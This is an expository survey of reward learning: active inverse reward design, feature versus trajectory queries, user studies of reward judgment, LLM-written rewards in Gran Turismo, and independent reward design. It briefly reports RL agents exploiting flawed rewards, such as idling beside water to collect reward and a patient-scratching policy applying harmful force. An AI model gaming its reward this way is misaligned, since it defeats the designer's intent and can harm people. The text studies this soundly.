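For a feature query, the agent has to plan again whenever it tries new fixed weights, whereas for a discrete query it can reuse trajectories stored in advance. Even the slowest settings took only a few seconds per question on one graphics processor, but the environments were small. Liampas left feature queries out of his follow-up because of performance issues.

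### Results with the simulated designer

Mindermann and colleagues compared three ways of building a question with one free weight, using the same kind of simulated designer as for discrete queries. The agent could choose the free feature at random or by information gain, with all other weights fixed at zero in both cases, or it could optimize both the choice of feature and the values of the fixed weights. Optimizing both worked best. Optimizing only the feature still gave good results and took less computation.

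The good result with zeros is a little surprising. When every other weight is zero, mainly the sign of the free weight matters. Depending on that sign, the assistant books the flight with the most of that feature or the one with the least. Alice then indicates which of these two flights she prefers, taking all their features into account. A series of such coarse comparisons was apparently enough to learn a good deal about 20 weights, at least in environments where the experimenters generated all the features in the same way.

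They also compared the two query types by cumulative regret, the sum of the test regrets after each question. Feature queries did well even with a single free weight. The advantage of larger discrete queries on this measure depended on the unrealistic assumption that they are no harder to answer than smaller ones. The same doubt applies to sliders, because a person would have to try several positions and look at the behavior each time. The experiment counted all of this as one question and did not make the simulated designer more likely to err.

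### Learning a quadratic reward from linear questions

So far the intended reward has been a weighted sum of features, but real preferences often depend on combinations of features. Alice might mind an overnight flight only if it has a layover, because she would have to spend the night in an airport. A *quadratic* reward can express this because it also gives weights to products of features. With 20 features there are 190 different pairs, far too many to ask about one by one.

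Mindermann and colleagues tested whether the agent could infer a quadratic reward while asking only about linear ones. This is possible because the designer model scores the behavior a proxy produces and doesn't compare the proxy's weights with those of the intended reward. When a linear proxy leads to a flight, Alice judges the whole flight, and her judgment reflects the combinations she cares about. In this test, feature queries with one free weight beat both randomly chosen feature queries and repeated rounds of full inverse reward design.

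The experiment also included an agent that wrongly assumed the intended reward was linear. Its uncertainty became low, but its regret in the test environments stayed high. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the candidate rewards the agent considers. If the intended reward isn't among them, the probability concentrates on the candidates that fit the answers best, and the agent becomes confident in a wrong reward. In Alice's case, an agent that assumes a linear reward and has seen her reject overnight flights with layovers would also avoid a nonstop overnight flight she would have liked.

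This failure is hard for the agent to notice. If it stops asking questions when no remaining question is likely to be informative, it would also stop here. Cautious planning wouldn't help much either, because it relies on disagreement among the rewards the agent still considers plausible. Low uncertainty is therefore reassuring only if there is an independent reason to think the list of candidate rewards is broad enough.

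The successful agent's finite list of candidates also included the intended reward again, an advantage a real agent would lack. Picking one entry from a list of a given length takes the same amount of information however many terms the reward has. The experiment therefore shows that linear questions can tell quadratic rewards apart, but not that 20 such questions would determine hundreds of unknown weights.

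Mindermann and colleagues wrote that they had seen no other method that could infer rewards over low-level features from questions about interpretable ones. But a person comparing trajectories doesn't need to see any reward function. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) learn nonlinear rewards from such comparisons, using a statistical model that doesn't assume a particular formula for the reward.

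### Asking about rewards or about trajectories

The main alternative at the time was active trajectory comparison. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) have the agent generate two trajectories and ask a person which is better. They tested this in simulated driving among other moving cars. Subject to the car's dynamics, the agent looks for the pair whose answer should rule out the largest volume of candidate weights. They derived a bound on the number of questions the method needs to converge, and found that it converged faster than methods that didn't choose or generate their questions actively. They also ran a study with real people, which has not been done for active inverse reward design.

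Trajectory questions can show behaviors that no reward question can. Suppose the training environment offers a 6-dollar overnight flight and three daytime flights that differ only in price, at 8, 9 and 10 dollars. A linear reward can favor the cheapest or the most expensive daytime flight, but it never makes the 9-dollar flight the single best choice. With reward questions, the agent can therefore find out whether Alice would pay 2 or 4 dollars more to avoid the overnight flight, but it can't ask about 3, whereas a trajectory question could show her the 9-dollar flight.

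Sadigh and colleagues used the volume-based criterion that favors nearly identical trajectories. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that using information gain led to fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions, and therefore to faster learning.

Mindermann and colleagues claim that reward questions in general have two advantages, a smaller space to search and behaviors that make sense to the designer. A trajectory method can share these advantages if it searches through rewards to find its trajectories. For example, *APReL*, by Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, describes a 2019 method that selects two plausible but conflicting sets of weights, plans with each, and asks the person to compare the results.

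*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same method. The agent samples weights from its current beliefs, plans a trajectory with each sample, and shows the most informative pair. In a study with 25 participants, people gave these pairs a median rating of 6 out of 7 for how easy it was to choose, compared with 4.5 for pairs taken from random trajectories. The learned rewards also correlated better with the intended ones, with medians of 0.97 against 0.75 in a tabletop task and 0.78 against 0.57 in a delivery task, although the tabletop difference was not statistically significant. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from another part of the method, which redesigns the environment for each question.

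If the designer answers a discrete query by looking at the behaviors, the query is nearly the same as asking the designer to compare trajectories. With two options, even the formula for the answer is the same. The choice between asking about rewards and asking about trajectories therefore matters mostly for feature queries, where the designer sets weights directly.

Mindermann and colleagues claim that one advantage of feature queries is that Alice can set interpretable weights directly, without looking at trajectories. This fits poorly with their designer model. Suppose the agent fixes the price weight at −2 per dollar instead of −1 and keeps the layover weight at +3. Alice's real overnight penalty is 3, but if she enters that number, the assistant books the overnight flight, because avoiding it would take a penalty above 4. The agent then concludes that she prefers the overnight flight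 to the 8-dollar daytime one, when the reverse is true. If she had looked at the flights, she would have raised the penalty above 4. Entering weights directly is only safe when the fixed weights happen to match her own, and the agent doesn't choose them to match.

People also find it hard to set weights without seeing the behavior they produce. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune the eight weights of a simulated moon lander to match an expert's preferences. The participants could watch 15 pairs of recorded landings and see the total reward their weights gave each landing, but they didn't see what an agent would learn from those weights. Agents trained on the resulting rewards touched down on the pad in only 20% of attempts. A second group also saw a score for how well their weights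 agreed with the expert's choices, and their agents touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts. Participants changed the weights about 50 times on average without the score and 44 times with it. The groups had only five and six members, and setting one weight should be easier than setting eight, but the study gives little support to the idea that designers can set weights well without seeing the resulting behavior.

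Mindermann and colleagues also point out that a feature query can cover hundreds of rewards without overwhelming Alice. Three sliders with nine positions each give 729 combinations, whereas a choice between two trajectories yields at most one bit. But many settings lead to the same behavior, and in the flight example a slider of any length switches between just two flights. Trajectory queries can also yield more than one bit. Ranking five trajectories has 120 possible answers and yields up to 6.9 bits, though it takes more work than choosing between two. User studies would have to test whether a slider is easier than a ranking.

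Better evidence supports the idea behind feature queries, that people answer more easily when a question concerns only a few features. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) showed people two driving trajectories and asked which they preferred and which feature was most responsible. (They also call this a feature query, but nobody sets any weights.) In a small pilot, they estimated a rationality parameter of 5.65 when people answered both questions and 1.6 when people only compared trajectories. At these values, a person choosing between two trajectories whose rewards differ by 1 would pick the better one 99.6% of the time instead of 83%. One possible reason for the higher value is that their method selected pairs that differed in very few features. In the main study, ten people answered 20 questions of each type. When they later compared the results, they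 chose the trajectory learned with the feature answers 74% of the time.

Merker and colleagues tried something similar by telling people which feature the robot was unsure about before they compared two trajectories. In the study with the coffee-carrying robot, these explanations improved the learned reward, made the questions easier and lowered the reported workload, but participants didn't significantly prefer them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without the explanations.

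In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, directing attention to it helped at first, but the learned behavior later got worse. The answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest. This should be less of a problem with feature queries, because Alice judges the whole behavior and the agent can free a different weight in the next question.

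## How well people judge candidate rewards

The simulated designers in the flight and grid experiments almost always picked the better of two rewards because the experimenters programmed them to. A real designer has to judge which reward is better, either by predicting behavior from the weights or by watching the behavior each reward produces. Researchers have studied people doing both.

### Choosing a reward on an expert's behalf

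In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 reinforcement learning practitioners pairs of reward functions and asked which better matched a domain expert's ranking of 12 recorded trajectories. The task was the grid world that Booth and colleagues had used, where an agent has to keep itself fed. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Participants could watch the recordings, but not the behavior that either reward function would produce. The researchers generated the expert's ranking from the task's own score, the number of steps the agent spends fed, so the expert was perfectly consistent.

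Each participant made four choices under each of three conditions:

| What participants saw | Better reward chosen | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 65% | 3.19 |
| The functions and an alignment score for each | 93% | 1.96 |
| The functions, the scores and a plot comparing the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

When shown only the reward functions, 55% of the participants did no better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, though three made no mistakes. Six participants spent more time without the scores than with them and still chose less accurately. One found it difficult to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen."

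In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward were fed for fewer than two of 200 steps, compared with 30 to 52 steps for the better one. But the worse rewards look sensible. One gives 1 point for each step the agent is fed, 0.2 for each step it is hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 for each step it is both. An agent can collect the 0.2 indefinitely by standing next to the water. Muslimani and colleagues picked rewards that rate each state plausibly on its own, so people might judge ordinary pairs more accurately.

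In the designer model, picking the better of two options 65% of the time corresponds to a $\beta\Delta$ of about 0.6, where $\Delta$ is the difference in intended reward. For two randomly chosen flights in the simulations, $\beta\Delta$ was about 10. A yes-or-no answer that is right 65% of the time provides at most 0.07 bits, so it would take about 300 such answers to get the 20 bits needed to identify one reward among a million. At 93%, an answer provides up to 0.63 bits, and about 32 answers would be enough. These figures treat all participants as equally reliable, but some were more reliable than others. An agent that knew which designers read rewards well could learn more from their answers.

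### How the alignment score works

The score in this study is the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. It compares the order in which a person ranks a set of trajectories with the order of their total rewards under a candidate reward function. For every pair the person has ranked, the computer checks whether the reward function ranks the two trajectories the same way. Let $A$ be the number of pairs on which they agree and $B$ the number on which they disagree. $T_r$ counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward function, and $T_h$ those that are tied only for the person. The score is

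$$\sigma = \frac{A - B}{\sqrt{(A + B + T_r)(A + B + T_h)}}.$$

It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Doubling all the weights doesn't change it, since only the order counts.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a self-driving car. A candidate reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns 4 on average, more than a parked car, but most people would rather the car stayed parked. The reward function's ranking matches theirs on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

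The example also shows a weakness of the coefficient, which counts disagreements without regard to how much they matter to the person. A reward that favors driving with a one-in-ten chance of a crash over not driving at all still gets 0.67, which sounds fairly good. The designer model, by contrast, treats a serious mistake as much less likely than a slight one.

The expert also has to rank the trajectories first, and the study did not count the time this takes. Twelve trajectories may be enough in a world this small. Across 54 reward functions, scores based on 12 had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200, and the correlation rose to 0.93 with 25. The researchers picked trajectories that ranged from poor to good performance because a set of similar ones could miss a fault in the reward.

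The participants' success with the score is mostly evidence that the score works. Someone who simply picked the reward with the higher number would have needed no understanding of either function. If the expert's ranking is available anyway, a computer can also use it to find the weights. Muslimani and colleagues took this step in the 2026 study where practitioners tuned the weights of a moon lander. The score had lowered the participants' workload by 30%, but tuning by hand was still laborious, so the researchers turned the score into a smooth function that a computer can maximize:

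$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(r(\xi_1) - r(\xi_2))\big)\right].$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the expert prefers trajectory $\xi_1$ and −1 if the expert prefers $\xi_2$, and a larger $\alpha$ brings the function closer to a plain count of agreements. In three simulated control tasks, the resulting rewards did at least as well as those learned with the usual method for learning from preferences. But this procedure returns a single reward function, so the agent doesn't learn which other rewards would fit the expert's preferences equally well.

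### Goals and rewards from people without AI expertise

Someone can know a task well without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. In the three small tasks they used, a robot had to deliver a suitcase, a robot had to stack blocks, and a self-driving car had to pick up a passenger and recharge its battery. Half the participants watched a video of the desired behavior and specified it both as a goal and as a reward. They gave the goal by ticking the facts that should be true at the end, and the reward by filling in a table of scores for taking a particular action while a particular fact was true.

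Rani and colleagues call a specification *underspecified* if other behaviors would satisfy it just as well as the one in the video. It is *overspecified* if it singles out the right behavior but a shorter specification would have done so too. The 15 participants produced 45 specifications of each kind:

| Result | Goals | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and as short as possible | 4% | 2% |
| Correct but overspecified | 13% | 36% |
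| Correct but underspecified | – | 9% |
| Incorrect | 82% | 53% |

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, goals were not easier to get right than rewards, and people did not specify too little more often than too much. Many participants listed facts that had been true only along the way, such as the robot holding the suitcase it later put down, and so asked for an end state that was impossible to reach. When the researchers added animations to the videos to show facts becoming false, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In another variant with 15 people, where scores depended only on facts, not actions, both figures were 67%. The apparent advantage of rewards in the main study therefore came largely from a misunderstanding about goals.

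Overspecified rewards do little harm to inverse reward design, which ignores a superfluous score if it doesn't affect behavior in training. Underspecified rewards are harder to handle because they make several behaviors equally good, so the agent can't infer which one the designer intended.

The other 15 participants had the task closest to a discrete query. They saw a goal or a reward and chose which of three videos showed the resulting behavior. They were right for 93% of the goals and 91% of the rewards, with no significant difference in workload or time. Writing a reward, however, took about 80% longer than writing a goal, and the participants who wrote them rated the workload at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals.

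People with little AI training read rewards correctly 91% of the time, while practitioners managed 65%. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of this gap. In the study by Rani and colleagues, the outcome of every action was certain and the behavior was short. In the feeding task, rewards add up over 200 steps, and only 30% of the experts in the study by Booth and colleagues mentioned this. Rani and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to larger or less predictable tasks. Designers can probably read the weights of a reward when they can trace its consequences step by step, but not when those consequences depend on long sums.

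### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

Watching the behavior avoids this arithmetic, but the behavior also depends on the algorithm that produced it. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the feeding task with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action. They ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. A reward's rank depended heavily on the setting. The correlation between the rankings was 0.07 when they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 for two different learning rates.

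Changing the whole algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers compared four algorithms on 107 expert-written rewards, all of which encoded the task correctly in easy layouts. The highest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25, and most were close to zero. Under one of these rewards, an agent using the DDQN algorithm was fed for about 232,000 of a million training steps, while one using A2C was fed for 107 steps. A clear difference remained when the researchers repeated the comparison 30 times.

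A designer who works by trial and error ends up with a reward that suits a particular algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. They tested the rewards using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. Fifteen of the 22 experts had discarded a reward that did much better than their submitted one with at least one of the algorithms. One expert's discarded reward kept a DDQN agent fed for about 138,000 steps, while the submitted one kept it fed for about 1,000. The tests did not use the algorithm and settings each expert had chosen, so the submitted rewards may have been good choices for those.

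This is a problem for inverse reward design, which assumes that the agent knows what behavior the designer saw. Take the earlier choice between ten steps on dirt and six across grass, with candidate grass penalties of 0, 2 and 5. Suppose the designer's real penalty is 2, but she writes a reward with a penalty of only 0.5. The best plan under that reward crosses the grass, scoring −9 against −10 for the dirt. Her learning algorithm misses this small difference and takes the dirt, so she is satisfied. The agent plans exactly, finds that her reward leads across the grass, and concludes that she chose the grass route. With $\beta = 0.5$, it then assigns 98% probability to a penalty of zero. A lower $\beta$ would make the agent less certain, but it would describe the designer badly, because she judged what she saw correctly.

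The agent can avoid the error if it scores the behavior the designer watched instead of planning again. Discrete queries make this easy because the agent produces and stores the trajectories it shows. For a reward the designer wrote on her own, the agent would need to know her training setup and the behavior her algorithm would have produced for other rewards she could have written. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to configure the learning algorithm. Only the statement of the task would then be evidence about the intended reward.

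### Candidates from a language model

In the methods so far, the candidate rewards differ only in how they weight predefined features. A language model can write the features as well. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for a racing game. The system takes a one-sentence instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship" and a commented list of the variables that describe the cars and track.

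One round of the system works as follows:

1. A language model writes ten reward functions as program code. Each is a weighted sum of simpler components, and the model also chooses the weights. If a function fails to run, the model repairs it.
2. An alignment score, a simpler version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, measures how well each reward agrees with the preferences collected in earlier rounds. The system keeps the best five.
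3. A learning algorithm trains an agent on each of these five rewards.
4. A vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, compares the agents in all ten possible pairs, using video and recorded driving data.
5. A person watches the agent that did best in these comparisons and comments on it in writing. The comment and the winning reward go into the instructions for the next round.

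After four rounds, the system trains a final agent for five times as long. Ma and colleagues ran the procedure ten times and compared the final agents with GT Sophy, an agent that beats top human players and uses a reward that experts had refined over a long period. All ten agents stayed within the limits the researchers had set for collisions and leaving the track, based on GT Sophy's own driving. Three also finished in better positions than GT Sophy on average. When the system wrote and trained only one reward per round, with the person still commenting, eight agents stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three stayed within the limits. The person's comments on one agent per round therefore made a large difference, though this person was always one of the researchers.

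The step that picks the best of five trained agents is close to a discrete query with five options. The system turns the ten pairwise preferences into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent $i$ a number $b_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{b_i}}{e^{b_i} + e^{b_j}}.$$

This is the designer model for two options, with $b_i$ in place of $\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi_i$. Each $b_i$ describes one agent and contains no features. Suppose a slower, cleaner driver is preferred to a faster one that bumps into other cars. A system with a posterior over the intended reward would raise its estimate of how much collisions matter and apply that to every reward it considers later. The Gran Turismo system instead raises $b_i$ for the cleaner driver, and the result can affect later rounds only through the alignment score and the instructions to the language model.

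The system also compares every pair, even when the result is easy to predict, instead of choosing the most informative comparisons. The alignment filter may even make the comparisons less informative, since it keeps the rewards that best fit earlier preferences, and those are likely to agree with one another. In practice, the filter probably had little effect either way. Ma and colleagues found that the score needed about 100 preferences to predict the winning agent reliably better than chance, and the system had at most 30 by the last round.

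Adding a posterior may be easier than it sounds. The researchers took one of the best rewards the language model had written and adjusted the weights of the others to match it as closely as possible. The average correlation rose to nearly 1, so the rewards differed mainly in their weights. An agent could treat the components in the code as features and infer a distribution over their weights, as in inverse reward design. Training time is a bigger obstacle. A full run for one racing agent takes about ten days, and the shortened runs used in each round take about two. At two days each, training the pool of 100 proxies that Mindermann and colleagues used would take about 200 days of machine time, although several machines could share the work.

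### People comparing trained agents

To check the vision-language model, Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents from the search. These people agreed with one another 79% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and people made independent errors at the same rate, each person would pick the better agent about 88% of the time. That is far more accurate than the practitioners who read reward functions without help, but each answer would still provide at most 0.46 bits of information. Some of the disagreement may reflect different views on how much aggression is sportsmanlike rather than error, so a single designer might be more consistent than the group.

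Few systems use people for these comparisons. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists 12 methods that revise rewards in response to trained agents, and in the versions it implements, eight of them rank the candidates by a benchmark score. This requires a correct measure of success to exist already. In the original version of REvolve, a method from 2025, people watch videos of two agents and pick the better one. Their choices give each reward a rating, like a chess rating, and the language model writes new rewards by altering and combining highly rated ones. The model's instructions also include people's written criticisms. REvolve did best overall among the six published methods in the benchmark's comparison, but that version used the benchmark score in place of people, so the result doesn't show how well human rankings work.

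The benchmark also provides evidence that finding better behavior is different from finding the intended reward. Its creators measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reward that came with the environment. Across the 40 combinations of ten robot-arm tasks and four methods, this distance fell significantly over five rounds in one combination and rose in ten. The environments' rewards are not necessarily the intended ones, but a search that was getting closer to what the designer wanted should usually have moved toward them.

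People can also judge only what they can see. The two raters in that study watched videos and scored how fully each agent had completed its task. Their scores correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score for the robot-arm tasks, where it is easy to see whether a button has been pressed. The correlation was 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the environment's reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Because a video doesn't show force, a designer might choose this policy over a gentler one that took longer to reach the itch. The agent would then infer that she doesn't mind the force.

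Alice's list of flights avoids this problem because it shows the price, the stops and the departure time. For a robot, the agent could display measurements such as force and speed next to each video. In the Gran Turismo study, the vision-language model agreed with people 63% of the time when it had only the video, and 74% when it also had the recorded driving data.

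## A separate reward for each environment: the grid-world and robot-arm studies

A designer who writes the reward herself, instead of choosing among candidates, has to make it work in every training environment. In a self-driving car example from *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), an engineer picks some representative traffic scenes and finds a reward that works in all of them. The car almost inevitably misbehaves in a new scene, so the engineer adds that scene to the set and looks for a reward that works in the larger set.

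An invented example shows why this is slow. A robot can travel on road or on gravel, with a penalty of 1 for each road cell and $g$ for each gravel cell. The designer can tell which route is right but can't say what $g$ should be. In environment A, the robot can cross three gravel cells or follow six road cells, and she wants it to take the road. The road has the lower total penalty only when $3g > 6$, so $g$ has to be above 2. In environment B, the robot can cross two gravel cells or follow eight road cells, and she wants it to cross the gravel, so $g$ has to be below 4.

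She starts with a gravel cost of 10. The robot takes the road in A, as she wanted, but it also takes the road in B, where the gravel route totals 20 and the road 8. She lowers the cost to 1.5, which fixes B but breaks A, then raises it to 5, which fixes A but breaks B again. Eventually she tries 3, and both routes are right. This takes a few minutes at most with a single unknown cost, but with five terrains and five environments, changing one weight can alter the route in several environments at once.

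*Joint design* means writing one reward that has to work in all training environments. Ratner and colleagues propose *independent design*, in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment. She could then have stopped at 10 for A and at 1.5 for B. Suppose instead that she picks gravel penalties at random between 0 and 10, and that 80% of them work in A, 40% in B, and only 20% in both. Working separately, she needs an average of 1.25 attempts for A and 2.5 for B, for a total of 3.75 planner runs. Working jointly, she needs an average of five attempts, each run in both environments, for a total of ten planner runs. Real designers don't guess at random, but for them too, fewer rewards work in every environment than in any single one.

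### Why averaging the rewards fails

The designer now has two rewards, but the robot needs one that it can use in new environments. A gravel penalty of 10 fails in B, and one of 1.5 fails in A. Their average, 5.75, also fails in B, because the two gravel cells there add up to 11.5 and the robot takes the eight road cells instead.

The average also depends on the units she chose. In B, she could have written a penalty of 10 for road and 15 for gravel. The ratio is still 1.5, so the robot takes the same route and she has no reason to prefer one version to the other. But averaging this reward with the one for A gives 5.5 for road and 12.5 for gravel, a ratio of about 2.3, which works in both environments. Averaging is therefore not a sound way to combine rewards, because its success depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

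Averaging wrongly treats the written numbers as estimates of $g$. A cost of 10 in A implies only that $g$ is above 2, because every cost above 2 leads to the same route there. A cost of 1.5 in B implies only that $g$ is below 4. So the two rewards don't conflict, and together they place $g$ between 2 and 4.

More effort in one environment would not have given the same result. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove this for an ideal teacher who gives demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops rather than written rewards. This feedback constrains the weights only through differences between the feature totals of possible trajectories. If a second environment offers a difference that no combination of differences from the first can produce, some wrong reward fits every answer the teacher could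 give in the first environment, and feedback in the second rules it out. In A, the only difference is between six road cells and three gravel cells, so the designer would be judging that one exchange however many questions they answered. B adds a different exchange, eight road cells for two gravel cells.

A second environment doesn't always add information. Larian and colleagues describe two grid worlds with the same two kinds of cell in different layouts. Every reward that fits the right behavior in the first layout also works in the second, but the reverse is not true. Someone who taught the robot only in the second layout could leave it with a reward that fails in the first.

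### Combining the rewards by inference

Ratner and colleagues combine the separate rewards with the designer model from inverse reward design. For $N$ training environments $\tilde M_1, \dots, \tilde M_N$ and the proxies $\tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N$ that the designer wrote for them, the posterior over the intended weights is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \;\propto\; P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i).$$

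Each factor measures how likely a designer with intended weights $w$ would be to write proxy $\tilde w_i$ when looking only at environment $\tilde M_i$. The formula multiplies the factors because it assumes *conditional independence*, which means that, given the intended reward, what the designer writes for one environment doesn't depend on what she wrote for the others. A designer who repeats the same mistake everywhere violates this assumption.

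In the gravel example, suppose $g$ has four candidate values, all equally likely at the start: the two costs the designer wrote, their average, and 3. Suppose also that $\beta$ is 1 and that she chooses between two proxies in each environment, one for each route.

| Candidate $g$ | Probability that she picks the road in A | Probability that she picks the gravel in B | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
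| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 80% |
| 5.75 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.000006 | 0.000006 | 0% |

The value 10 does worst, although the designer wrote it herself. It fits her choice in A perfectly, but a designer who minded gravel that much would almost never send the robot across it in B. Because the formula multiplies the probabilities, a very low probability in one environment is enough to rule out a candidate. The value 1.5 keeps some probability because the mistake it implies is small. If the true gravel penalty were 1.5, taking the road in A would lose her only 1.5 points, and with $\beta$ at 1 the model gives a mistake of that size a probability of about one in five.

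The posterior mean is about 2.8, which gives the right route in both environments. Averaging works if the agent averages candidates that already account for every environment. With linear rewards, requiring one trajectory to earn more reward than another divides the space of weights along a flat boundary. The weights that work in all the environments lie on the correct side of every boundary, and so does any average of them. The designer's 10 and 1.5 each satisfy only one environment, so their average is not guaranteed to work in both.

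A posterior usually includes some candidates on the wrong side of a boundary, so its mean can still lead to the wrong behavior. With $\beta = 0.1$, the agent assumes the designer's rewards are so unreliable that the two she provides barely change the posterior. The posterior mean is 4.7, close to the prior mean of 5.1, and the robot takes the road in B.

### Computing the posterior

With several weights there are too many candidates to list in a table. Ratner and colleagues use the following procedure:

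1. The agent plans with each written reward in the environment it belongs to, and records the trajectory.
2. For each environment, it estimates the normalizing constant of the designer model. It draws $K$ random proxies, finds the best trajectory $\xi_k$ for each, and averages their scores under the candidate weights:
$$\hat Z_i(w) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \phi(\xi_k)\right).$$
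3. It draws samples from the posterior with the Metropolis algorithm, which moves step by step from one candidate to another.
4. It plans in the new environment with the average of the sampled weights.

The second step is a Monte Carlo estimate, similar to the random-sample approximation in the original inverse reward design method. Suppose the agent tries ten gravel costs in environment A, spaced evenly from 0.5 to 9.5. The two costs below 2 produce a route across the gravel, which scores $-3g$, and the other eight produce a route along the road, which scores −6. With $\beta = 1$, the estimate is $(2e^{-3g} + 8e^{-6})/10$. Since the agent can reuse the ten routes for every value of $g$, five environments require only $5K$ planning problems, plus one for each written reward.

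Ratner and colleagues draw the random weights between 0 and 1. The upper limit matters little, since only the ratios between the weights affect behavior. Excluding negative weights is more restrictive, because it fixes in advance whether each feature counts for or against a trajectory.

The Metropolis algorithm starts at some candidate and proposes a nearby one. If the proposal has a higher posterior probability than the current candidate, the algorithm moves there. If it has a lower one, the algorithm moves with a probability equal to the proposal's posterior probability divided by the current candidate's. In the gravel example, it always accepts a step from 1.5 to 3, but accepts a step from 3 to 1.5 22% of the time. After many steps, the share of time it has spent at each candidate approaches that candidate's posterior probability.

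Only ratios matter here, so the agent never has to compute the constant that makes the posterior sum to one. It can't skip the constants inside the designer model, because they depend on the candidate $w$ and so don't cancel when the algorithm compares two candidates. This is why the second step is necessary. Statisticians call such a posterior *doubly intractable*.

The same inference could combine answers that each cover only part of a reward. Ratner and colleagues mention an existing interface in which users set a trade-off among three objectives at a time. Several such answers could together determine a trade-off among any number of objectives. This approach would resemble the feature queries of active inverse reward design, except that the designer would supply the partial answers without the agent choosing what to ask.

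### Giving joint design the same inference

If the robot optimized the jointly written reward directly, as robots normally do, comparing the two design processes would reflect the choice an engineer faces in practice, but it would not isolate the effect of writing separate rewards. The independent condition also includes an inference step that treats those rewards as evidence, and the joint condition would have no such step. If independent design came out ahead, the inference alone might be responsible.

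Ratner and colleagues therefore also test *IRD-augmented* joint design, where IRD stands for inverse reward design. The designer still writes one reward for all the environments, but the agent treats it as evidence. It uses a designer model in which she has written that same reward $\tilde w$ in every environment:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M_{1:N}) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M_i).$$

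Inferring the intended reward can work better than using the designer's reward as written. Suppose the intended cost is 3 per gravel cell, but the designer chooses 3.9, which works in both A and B. In a test environment where the robot must cross either two gravel cells or seven road cells, it should cross the gravel. A robot that takes her reward literally follows the road, because the gravel would cost 7.8 and the road costs 7, and it loses 1 point under the intended reward. A robot that infers a mean cost of 2.8 from her reward crosses the gravel.

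In augmented joint design, a joint reward of 3.9 leads to the road in A and the gravel in B, as the separate rewards of 10 and 1.5 do, so the agent ends up with practically the same posterior as with independent design. The choice of process hardly affects the inference when the designer gets every training environment right. If independent design still has lower regret than augmented joint design, the likely reason is that people who work on all the environments at once more often leave some of them wrong, or further from right.

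### The two studies

In the grid-world study, 30 people designed rewards for an agent that moved between neighboring cells, including diagonally, across five kinds of terrain. They set the weight of each terrain with a slider and could compare the resulting path with a desired one. Every participant used both independent design, which presented five environments separately, and joint design, which presented the same five together.

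Ratner and colleagues chose the environments by hand to resemble a realistic robotics task. No two environments had the same mix of terrains, and none contained all five. The researchers compare this with a self-driving car, which rarely encounters every kind of weather, traffic and road layout in one place. In independent design, at least one slider therefore had no effect in each environment, so participants had fewer trade-offs to get right at a time.

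The desired path in each environment was the best one under a hidden reward. The experimenters knew this reward, which let them measure regret exactly in 100 randomly generated test environments.

The second study had 60 participants and used a simulation of the Jaco, a robot arm with seven joints, in a household scene with a table, a vase and a person. Three of the four features measured how close the arm's hand was to the person's head, the person's torso and the vase, using a function that peaks at the object and falls off smoothly with distance. The fourth was the hand's distance from the table. The planner, TrajOpt, computed paths by numerical optimization. Participants again moved sliders, ran the simulation and tried to get the arm's motion close to a desired trajectory.

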